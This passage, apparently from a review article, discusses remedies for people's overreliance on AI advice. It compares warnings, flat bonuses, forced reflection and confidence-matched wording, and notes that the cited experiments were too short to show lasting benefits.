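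False beliefs about the AI also matter. Bahner's students changed how they monitored the aid after seeing it fail, although they had all already heard that it could. Marcoccia's participants stayed confident even when errors cost them money, and more pay is a poor remedy for people who already believe the answer is right.

These remedies provide little evidence about fluency, because none of them changed how easy the text was to read while keeping its content the same. In the analysis by Steyvers and colleagues, matching a model's wording to its confidence helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, but it did so by giving them information they lacked. The evidence for anchoring is only indirect, because designs that make people answer before seeing the AI's answer also make them think.

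The remedies most likely to help people tell good answers from bad ones give information about the particular answer, such as where it came from or how confident the AI is in it. Warnings and flat bonuses apply to good and bad answers alike, so they can easily turn overreliance into underreliance. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) notes that this has happened in some studies and that other remedies have backfired. Forced reflection also applied to every suggestion, but people used the extra thought to reject more wrong suggestions than right ones.

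The experiments that report their length were too short to show whether any benefit lasts. Buçinca's participants took about 15 minutes and Holstein's about 12, and Bahner's students were trained and tested on the same day. The effect of that training did last through nine faults in a row that the aid handled correctly. But someone who uses a good chatbot for months may see hundreds of correct answers between noticeable failures.
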